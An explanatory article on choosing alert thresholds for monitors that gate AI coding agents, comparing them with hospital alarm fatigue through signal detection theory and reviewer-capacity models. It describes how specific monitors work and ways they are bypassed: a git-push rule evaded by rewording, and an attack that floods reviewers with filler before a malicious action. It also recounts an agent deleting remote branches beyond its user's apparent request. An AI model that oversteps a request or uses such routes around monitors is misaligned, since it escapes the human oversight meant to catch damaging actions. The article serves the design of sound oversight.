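# Setting Alert Thresholds for AI Agent Monitors: Lessons from Hospital Alarm Fatigue

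## Agent monitors, alert thresholds and alarm fatigue

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It plans a step, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and plans the next step. Coding agents now change shared code and start jobs on company servers, and one wrong command can do irreversible damage. Some companies therefore run an agent monitor. The monitor is software, often a second language model, that examines the agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. It misses some harmful actions and flags some harmless ones, so human reviewers, whose attention is limited, have to judge some of what it flags.

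Hospitals have had a similar arrangement for decades. Bedside machines sound alarms, nurses decide whether to act, and most of the alarms need no action. Nurses who hear such alarms all day start to respond late or switch them off, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Something like it has appeared among people who supervise agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that "approval fatigue" is a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the wider condition, in which agents act faster than people can review and people approve actions by reflex.

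### One action, from command to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a programmer asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code. Local branches sit on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches sit on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the local branches.

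The simplest kind of monitor scores the risk of each action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a guard that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and compares it with an alert threshold. Actions that score below the threshold run, and those at or above it wait for a person. If the deletion scores 80 and the threshold is 35, the agent pauses, and the reviewer reads the command next to the vague request and refuses it. If the threshold is 90, the agent deletes the branches without an alert.

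A very low threshold can flag many harmless actions along with the harmful ones. Turan tested a guard at different thresholds on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. It sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer at a threshold of 10 and 26% at 35.

Anthropic's system for its coding agent, Claude Code, uses no numerical score. Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file. A fast classifier then gives a yes-or-no verdict on each remaining action, with instructions to err towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. A sequence like this, where each stage examines only what the previous one flagged, is called a cascade. The system would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason and an instruction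 to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks a person. Passing a case to a more capable or more senior judge, whether a model or a person, is called escalation.

Turan's guard and Anthropic's classifier are both gates, which check an action before it runs. A monitor can also check actions after they run. The trade outlet IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to investigate. Such a monitor could not have prevented the deletion, but it would have reported it to someone who could perhaps restore the branches. An alert from a gate holds up somebody's work, which gives the reviewer a reason to click "approve" quickly. Reviewers can spend more time on a report about a finished session because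 nobody is waiting for it, but they can also leave it unread.

Some gates do not depend on the monitor's judgment. Anthropic's documentation explains how users can require an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny the command, whenever a command begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. The rule matches only that wording, so a push written another way gets past it.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

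Each decision to flag an action or let it pass has four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful action is a hit, and letting one pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting one pass is a correct pass.

In Anthropic's measurements, the full cascade flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With only 52 actions in that sample, the 17% is rough. The table applies both rates to 100,000 actions and assumes that 100 of them are harmful.

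| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 83 (hits) | 17 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless action | 400 (false alarms) | 99,500 (correct passes) | 99,900 |
| Total | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

Four ratios from this table come up throughout the subject:

- Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags: 83 of 100, or 83%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags: 400 of 99,900, or 0.4%.
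- The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 0.1%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem: 83 of 483, or about 17%.

The reviewer sees only the alerts, not the misses or the 99,500 correct passes. Five out of six of those alerts are false, even though the monitor flags about one harmless action in 250. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, about 2% of the same monitor's alerts would be real.

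Hospital alerts can be sorted the same way, though some don't fit clearly into one category. The review *From perception to response* cites a trial in which a wearable monitor produced 94 alerts about patients' vital signs. Two clinicians reviewed the records and judged 33 alerts true and 41 false, but could not decide about the other 20. The positive predictive value was therefore 35%, or higher if some of the undecided alerts were true.

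Labeling agent actions raises the same difficulty. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions in three roles, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more often or less often than these simulated ones. Still, "harmful" in the table is somebody's judgment, and another competent person might move some actions from one row to the other.

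### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) studied the monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors use sensors to track each patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. Each measurement has a lower and an upper limit, and the monitor beeps or displays a message when a reading stays outside them for a few seconds. Separate algorithms search the heart trace for dangerous rhythms. The alarms for the deadliest of these, such as a stopped heart, "latch", which means they sound until a clinician silences them.

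The alarms had four levels of urgency. A crisis sounded three beeps repeatedly, a warning sounded two, an advisory sounded one, and a message was silent text. A heart rate below 50 or above 130 was a warning. The San Francisco hospital had changed some of the manufacturer's default levels. For example, a very short run of rapid beats from the lower chambers of the heart was a crisis by default but an advisory at this hospital, so the same heart rhythm could trigger alarms of different urgency in different hospitals.

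How long a reading must stay past the limit before the alarm sounds matters as much as the limit itself. *A Strategy to Reduce Critical Cardiorespiratory Alarms due to Intermittent Enteral Feeding* (Joshi, van Pul and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch unit for premature babies where the oxygen alarm sounded only after the reading had stayed below 80% for ten seconds, while the alarm for a slow heart sounded at once. The wearable monitor with the 94 alerts waited at least 14 minutes. A delay spares nurses alarms for brief dips that correct themselves, but it also means a later warning when the dip is serious.

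Many alarms are false. When a patient brushes their teeth, for example, the movement can disturb the heart trace and set off an alarm for a lethal rhythm. Other alarms are true but require no action. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, as real, and found that in 93% of them the rhythm stopped too soon to warrant treatment. A better algorithm can reduce false alarms, but to reduce true alarms that require no action, a hospital has to change the limit, the delay or the tier.

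Definitions of "non-actionable" vary between authors. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* uses the term only for alarms that identify the patient's condition correctly but need no intervention. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, explain that the international standard for medical alarms counts an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counter a decline. Under that definition, false alarms are non-actionable too. This wider sense, which covers any alarm that calls for no response, whether false or true but unimportant, is more useful for measuring a reviewer's load.

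Agent monitors produce both false alarms and correct alerts that need no action. Claude Code's default rules, which the developer Simon Willison has reproduced, include one labelled "Git Destructive" that lists deleting remote branches. A monitor that mistook a local deletion for a remote one would raise a false alarm. If the programmer had plainly asked to delete the remote branches, an alert would be correct about the command but need no action. Both alerts would belong in the cell containing 400 in the table of counts.

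### What alarm fatigue means

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American medical center died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but no staff on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote federal investigators' finding that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

Alarm fatigue has no agreed definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined the term loosely or not at all. Its own working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. Reduced responsiveness is the part that matters for setting thresholds, so alarm fatigue here means slower, weaker or missing responses to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Much of the research measures something else. Questionnaires were the most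 common instrument in the review, and only six studies observed behavior or directly measured things such as response time. A nurse can find alarms exhausting and still answer every one, so a better questionnaire score is weak evidence that patients are safer.

### Tired, out of practice or distrustful

Tiredness is only one reason people miss signals, although the word "fatigue" suggests it is the cause. Psychologists have studied three separate problems that can look identical from outside, because in each a person fails to act on a real signal.

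The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory work on it in 1948. In a standard task named after him, people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause. If the vigilance decrement is why reviewers miss rare signals, they need shorter shifts and more interruptions.

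The low-prevalence effect means that searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Airport screeners and radiologists face it daily. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. They pooled 29 publications and found that people looking for rare targets demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target does not reliably change. Rest does not address the rarity of targets, which causes the effect. In the laboratory, a short burst of frequent targets with feedback on each answer has led people to keep reporting more readily when targets become rare again.

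Searchers generally miss more of a rare target than a common one even when they are equally alert for both, so boredom alone doesn't explain the misses. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes how experimenters test this, by mixing the two targets in the same session. The remedies for boredom and rarity can also conflict. Feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, but in the pooled search experiments, feedback after every trial was associated with a stronger bias against reporting targets, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

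Distrust is a reaction to the alarm system itself. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers who fear a miss above all set thresholds very low, so most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less and respond to its alarms more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Even a rested, well-practiced operator would do this, arguably with good reason, so the remedy is to raise the alarms' positive predictive value. The evidence is less clear on how closely people's responses track an alarm's reliability. The driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings of both high and low reliability, and it cites other simulator experiments in which compliance stayed much the same at different false alarm rates.

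On a real ward, the effects of tiredness, rare problems and distrust of the alarms are hard to tell apart. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers in Beijing for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Two of them said a few days off helped them respond again, which sounds like ordinary tiredness. A manager in the emergency department said that harm connected with alarms seemed rare and that "sometimes I don't pay that much attention to alarms". The manager's inattention could come from the rarity of harm, distrust of the alarms or a fair judgment of the odds. Tiredness, rarity and distrust can all affect a reviewer of agent alerts at once, because the queue is long, few of the alerts are real problems and the monitor is usually wrong.

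### Fewer alerts or more

Turan compares two guards for the same coding agent. Guard A sends its reviewer five actions a day, and Guard B sends five hundred. Guard B may not be safer, though most people would say it is. In Turan's simulation, sending every action to the reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending a moderate share. But Turan programmed the simulated reviewer to become less reliable after a fixed number of reviews, so the result shows only what would happen if people behaved that way.

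On its own, the fast first stage of Anthropic's two-stage cascade flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. Across the same 100,000 actions, it would send reviewers about 8,600 alerts, 93 of them real problems. The full cascade would send 483 alerts, 83 of them real problems. It therefore loses ten more harmful actions before anyone reviews them, and it catches more overall only if reviewers are accurate enough on the shorter queue to make up for that loss. If they would catch 70% of the real problems in the longer queue, they have to catch more than 78% in the shorter one.

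The arithmetic can't show whether sending people fewer alerts would catch more real problems, because that depends on how people respond. Hospitals have had this problem the longest, yet Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knows whether cutting non-actionable alarms there reduces alarm fatigue or improves responses.

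## The theory of thresholds when reviewers are limited

We can use theory to calculate how much reviewers' responses would have to deteriorate as the alert queue grows before a stricter threshold caught more harm. The amount is smaller than one might guess, though theory can't predict how people actually respond to a longer queue.

### Two overlapping sets of scores

Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes a detector that gives each event a score. Suppose a monitor scores every action a coding agent takes. Harmless actions mostly score low and harmful ones mostly score high, but the two sets of scores overlap, because deleting a folder of temporary files looks much like deleting a colleague's work. With any threshold in the overlap, the monitor misses some harmful actions and flags some harmless ones.

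In the simplest version of the theory, both sets of scores form bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity of the monitor, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the score at which the monitor starts to flag, so it is the alert threshold under another name. Anyone who knows a monitor's recall H and its false positive rate F can work out its sensitivity:

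d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A monitor with a d′ of 3 flags 93% of harmful actions and 7% of harmless ones when its threshold is midway between the peaks. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers those shares to 69% and 0.6%. The monitor can tell harmful actions from harmless ones equally well at both thresholds.

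Comparing d′ values can show whether a change to a monitor improved it or only made it stricter. The fast first stage of Anthropic's cascade has a d′ of about 2.9, and the full cascade has a d′ of about 3.6. The slower second stage therefore improves discrimination, although both figures are rough.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, list two advantages of signal detection theory: it measures accuracy separately from bias, and it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together. They also point out that it assumes every event is either signal or noise, with no overlap. Agent actions often don't fit this assumption. For instance, a push to a shared server may be harmful or harmless depending on what the user meant.

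### The best threshold if alerts cost nothing but time

A score's likelihood ratio is the number of times likelier that score is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. The theory's optimal rule is to flag an action when its likelihood ratio reaches a value called β*:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The first bracket, where p is the base rate of harmful actions, is the number of harmless actions for each harmful one. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, it equals 9,999. The second bracket compares the loss from flagging a harmless action (the value of a correct pass plus the cost of a false alarm) with the loss from passing a harmful one (the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss).

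The rule comes from comparing the expected gains from flagging and not flagging. Given a score, the odds that the action is harmful are the prior odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Flagging has the higher expected gain when those odds, multiplied by the stakes on a harmful action, exceed the stakes on a harmless one. Solving for the likelihood ratio gives β*.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the stakes on a harmful action are 1,000 times those on a harmless one. Then β* is about 10, which gives the monitor with a d′ of 3 a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. Out of 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, the monitor would raise about eight true alerts and 1,170 false ones. This threshold is optimal under the formula, even though more than 99% of the alerts are false. The formula assigns a fixed penalty to each false alarm and leaves out any effect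 on how the reviewer treats the next alert.

β* is also very sensitive to the mix of actions. In his test of a guard for coding agents, Turan set the cost of a false alarm at 1, the cost of letting through an action that needed approval at 5, and the cost of letting through one that should have been blocked at 50. The cheapest policy was then to send nearly everything to the reviewer. Turan puts this down to the 50-to-1 cost ratio and to the difficulty of the actions. The base rate matters at least as much, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by his own labels. With that mix and those costs, β* is about 1/40, so the guard should flag an action unless its score points strongly towards safety. With the same costs and one dangerous action in 10,000, β* would be about 470.

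### When harm is rare, most alerts are false

The positive predictive value follows from counting the two kinds of alert. Harmful actions that the monitor flags make up a share pH of all actions. Harmless actions that it flags make up (1 − p)F. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives:

Positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, and the result depends mainly on how F compares with p. If F is much larger than p, high recall can't compensate, because H can't exceed 1.

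In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how the rarity of intrusions affects the share of alarms that are real. His example is a small installation with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. An intrusion touches about ten records, so he grouped the records into 100,000 events. He assumed two intrusions a day, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic recall of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be real. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson wrote that by then no one would care when the alarm went off.

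Axelsson then compared published test results with his target of one false alarm in 100,000 events. Several detectors missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand, though a few came close. His arithmetic is sound, but his claim about the officer was a guess. He had found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he relied on studies of power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false.

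Collision warnings in cars have the same problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that most of a system's alarms can be false even when it has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, because collisions are so rare. For example, suppose a device detects 99% of impending collisions and sounds in 0.5% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in six of its alarms is correct. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, about one in 50 is correct.

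A designer can also use the formula to calculate the false positive rate that would give reviewers the positive predictive value they need. Suppose ten of 100,000 daily actions are harmful, recall is 80%, and half of all alerts should be real. The monitor would catch eight harmful actions a day, so it could raise at most eight false alarms, or one per 12,500 harmless actions. Anthropic's full cascade has a false positive rate of 0.4%, which is 50 times as high.

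Detectors have improved over the past twenty-six years, but the constraint remains. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts corresponded to true attacks.

Two responses don't require changing the detector. The first is to change what the monitor counts as an event, a choice that Axelsson admitted he had "somewhat skirted". Suppose the 100,000 agent actions belong to 2,000 trajectories, or whole tasks, and the ten harmful actions fall in ten different trajectories. The base rate per trajectory is then 0.5%, fifty times the rate per action. This helps only if the false positive rate rises by a smaller factor, and a long trajectory gives the monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. The second response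 is to change what an alert triggers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

### One monitor at two thresholds

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the company is choosing between a loose and a strict threshold. The last two rows of the table depend on an assumption about the reviewers.

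| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.2% |
| True alerts per day | 9.5 | 8 |
| False alerts per day | about 5,000 | about 200 |
| All alerts per day | about 5,009 | about 208 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| True alerts that reviewers act on rightly (assumed) | 10% | 70% |
| Harmful actions stopped per day | about 1 | 5.6 |

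The strict threshold misses four times as many harmful actions as the loose one (2 a day against 0.5), but reviewers still stop almost six times as many under it. The 10% and 70% reliability figures behind this result are invented, so we need to know how wrong they can be before the ranking reverses. The loose threshold flags 9.5 harmful actions a day and the strict one flags 8, and the number stopped is the number flagged multiplied by the reviewers' reliability. The loose threshold therefore stops more only if reliability in its long queue is above 84% of reliability in the strict threshold's short queue. If reviewers handle 70% of true alerts correctly in the short queue, the loose threshold stops more once they handle over 59% correctly in the long one. If they handle only 10% correctly in the long queue, the strict threshold stops more as long as they handle at least 12% correctly in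 the short one.

So the strict threshold is better even if reviewers' performance falls by only about one-sixth as the queue grows 24-fold. Lack of time alone could cause that decline, without any fatigue. At two minutes an alert, the long queue takes 167 hours of work a day and the short one takes seven. A single reviewer who read 240 alerts picked at random from the long queue each day, and judged every one correctly, would find on average fewer than one harmful action every two days.

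The rates in the table give a d′ of 3.3 for the loose setting and 3.7 for the strict one, so the two thresholds can't belong to a single monitor whose harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. They could belong to one monitor if the scores of harmful actions were about one and a half times as spread out as those of harmless ones, which is plausible because harm takes many forms. If the curves did have equal width and the loose setting's rates were right, recall at the strict setting would be 66%, and reviewers at that setting would stop 4.6 harmful actions at the same 70% reliability.

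### Recall multiplied by reliability

A company doesn't have to choose between only two settings. Let N be the number of alerts a day and r(N) the reviewers' reliability at that volume, meaning the share of true alerts on which they act rightly. Loosening the threshold raises N and recall H together. The share of harmful actions that the whole system stops is:

H × r(N)

If the best threshold lies somewhere between flagging nothing and flagging everything, then loosening it slightly must raise recall by the same proportion as it lowers reliability. Otherwise the company could do better by moving the threshold. Both changes are measured as proportions, not percentage points. When recall is already 90%, raising it by one percentage point would, by itself, increase what the system stops by little more than 1%.

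Suppose that reliability for the monitor in the example equals 500 / (500 + N). This curve is also made up, but it passes close to both assumed figures, giving 71% at 208 alerts and 9% at 5,009.

| False positive rate | Alerts per day | Recall | Assumed reliability | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 27 | 66% | 95% | 6.3 |
| 0.05% | 57 | 72% | 90% | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 108 | 76% | 82% | 6.2 |
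| 0.2% | 208 | 80% | 71% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 1,009 | 89% | 33% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 5,009 | 95% | 9% | 0.9 |

The best setting is near 57 alerts a day, where 10% more alerts would add about 1% to recall and take about 1% off reliability. The result hardly changes between 27 and 108 alerts, but a threshold that is far too loose does much worse. With ten times the reviewing capacity (5,000 in place of 500 in the formula), the best volume rises to about 360 alerts a day, and the system stops 7.8 harmful actions a day, about one and a half more than before.

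The best threshold would change if reliability followed a different curve. If reviewers judge perfectly up to a fixed number of alerts and never open the rest, the best threshold produces exactly that number. A looser one adds alerts that are less likely to be real than those already in the queue, and each added alert displaces one of them. If reliability didn't fall at all, the loosest threshold would be best. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the drop in analysts' accuracy as a shift goes on, which r(N) combines. Adding staff would quickly reduce the share left uninvestigated but might only partly reduce the drop in accuracy.

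Writing reliability as r(N) is a more serious simplification because it assumes that only alert volume matters. If reviewers miss harm because it is rare among their alerts, or because the monitor is usually wrong, reliability also depends on the positive predictive value. Doubling the number of reviewers halves each person's queue but doesn't change the share of real problems in it. A company that hired enough reviewers to handle the volume could still find that they don't trust the alerts.

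### The monitor and the reviewer as one detector

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the machine and the person as a single detection system. They considered factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts an operator, who then examines the evidence and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modeled the two as noisy channels that observe the same process and make partly correlated errors. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the pair, and that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting the machine to the operator's workload. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes their further finding that the pair may outperform the person alone only when the machine's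 false alarm rate is fairly low.

The formula for β* helps explain why, because it applies to the reviewer too. For a reviewer judging an alert, the base rate is the positive predictive value. In the example, the strict queue holds 25 false alerts for each true one, and the loose queue holds 526. Whatever the costs, a rational reviewer should therefore demand evidence 21 times as strong before refusing an action in the loose queue as in the strict one.

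The strict threshold does better than the loose one even in a model without reviewer fatigue. In this model, the reviewer judges each alert independently of the monitor, with a d′ of 2, and treats missing a harmful action as 50 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. With the strict threshold, the reviewer stops 7.3 harmful actions a day and wrongly refuses 51 harmless ones, compared with 4.1 and 74 with the loose threshold.

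The stricter threshold does better because the alert shows only that the score passed the threshold, so a barely suspicious action and a glaring one look the same. If the monitor also displayed the score, an ideal reviewer could weigh it and would lose only time from the looser threshold. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's. A reviewer who reads only the monitor's own explanation of an alert will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the review adds less.

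*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their criterion toward a machine's verdict, but by less than would be ideal.

### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan applied this reasoning to AI agents in a June 2026 simulation. It used 125 actions, of which he labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones a guard should block. Fifty-four of the actions were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised their purpose, for instance by encoding a command that deletes files. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest.

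The simulated reviewer follows a simple formula, in which ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity:

Reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it pass or if the guard escalates it and the reviewer wrongly approves it. Turan varied the threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through.

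| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the guard escalates 64% of all actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data on people. If a reviewer's reliability falls fast enough as load increases, escalating everything will let more dangerous actions through than escalating some smaller share.

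The exact figures deserve little weight. The reported 57% of dangerous actions getting through under full escalation partly reflects the order in which the actions came. The same formula would give about 52% if the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the queue. The best share to escalate, 64%, is no guide to practice either, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous and most escalations were therefore worth reviewing. In ordinary traffic, nearly every additional action escalated would be harmless, and the best share would be far smaller.

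The labels are also uncertain. A language model played the three reviewers. Their agreement with one another was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their majority verdict matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions.

The most useful part of the simulation may be the attack, in which an adversary hides one malicious action among harmless filler to wear the reviewer down first. Against a guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 filler actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. A guard that escalates 26% keeps the chance at zero until the attacker has sent about 100 filler actions, but by 250 it does no better than the first guard. These percentages depend on the assumed curve, but the weakness is old. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that a burglar should attack an alarm during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. Because an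 attacker can add alerts, a company can't treat alert volume as a fixed property of its own agents.

### Deferring to people who tire or run out of time

Turan credits his main ideas to research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to answer a question itself and when to pass it to a human expert. Most of that research assumes the expert is equally reliable all day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the expert's accuracy is constant. In its method, FALCON, accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already given the expert. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor, so after the warm-up each deferral makes later ones less valuable. The system learns by trial and error to get the most answers right while keeping the expert's share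 of the work within set limits.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on image classification with simulated experts. On a standard set of photographs, they averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between person and machine. When the expert tired rapidly, FALCON scored 72.4 and the best rival method 67.4. When the expert stayed sharp, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8. Accounting for fatigue therefore helps a lot only if fatigue is severe, and the size of the benefit depends on the fatigue curve the experimenters chose. For the photographs, the simulated experts' accuracy generally fell from a peak of 80–100% to a floor of 40–50%.

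FALCON also did best on the one curve from real people, radiologists whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms in a row. Their decline is much gentler than most of the simulated ones and leaves them at 85% of their starting recall. In the example with two thresholds, the ranking reversed at 84%, so a decline like theirs would make the loose and strict thresholds perform almost equally well. However, nobody knows what the radiologists' recall would have been after 5,000 readings.

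Capacity can also be a hard limit. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, note that a system that always picks the person most likely to be right would send every case to its best expert. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to err on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors while giving each expert the number of cases they can handle. They tested it on alerts about fraudulent bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. On average it cut the cost of errors by 8.4%. It clearly beat the rival deferral method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning alerts at random. DeCCaF treats analysts as equally accurate on the first and last cases of the day, so it can decide who should see an alert but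 can't represent how a full queue harms judgment.

A real reviewer's accuracy may not follow a standard curve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A person might also recover after lunch. The paper's system therefore assumes no curve, but tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when they weren't. It outperformed a system that ignored time on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were again simulated, although for the photographs the changes in their accuracy came from real annotators.

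Such a system needs feedback on whether the expert was right, and it can get that feedback only for cases it passed on. In agent monitoring, that feedback is often missing. The programmer usually complains when an action is wrongly refused, but a wrongly approved action may do its damage weeks later or go unnoticed, so a reviewer who has started to approve everything can appear to make no mistakes for a while.

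## Experiments on watching for rare events

A company that sets an alert threshold needs to know how reliably people judge alerts when few of them matter. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1940s. In vigilance experiments, people watch for brief signals. In search experiments, each picture usually stays on the screen until the person decides whether it contains a target, which is closer to reviewing an alert.

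### Two hours at the clock

Mackworth began his experiments after the Royal Air Force asked him to study how well people keep watch. His clock test simulated a radar display, and people spent two hours watching its pointer for double steps. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more gradually until the end. Noyes, in a short history of the subject, adds that people also took longer to report the double steps they saw. Shorter watches improved performance, and amphetamines improved it temporarily.

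Most of the loss in performance came early, so cutting the watch from two hours to one would still leave people performing at the reduced level for half of that hour.

### Less able, more cautious or not looking

People who report fewer signals may have lost sensitivity (d′), or they may have adopted a stricter criterion and become reluctant to report doubtful ones. Klein and Feltmate describe two 1963 studies that measured both. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

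Parasuraman (1979) proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the task loads memory. In one experiment, people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than usual. The second task loads memory because listeners have to remember the usual loudness. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that listeners grew more cautious, but sensitivity fell only when they listened for the louder tone at the fast rate.

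A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that the loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. They pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and compared sensitivity at the start and end of each task. The average drop was 0.71 on a standardized scale. Among fast tasks with simple sights or sounds, the drop was 0.72 when the task put a load on memory and 0.74 when it didn't.

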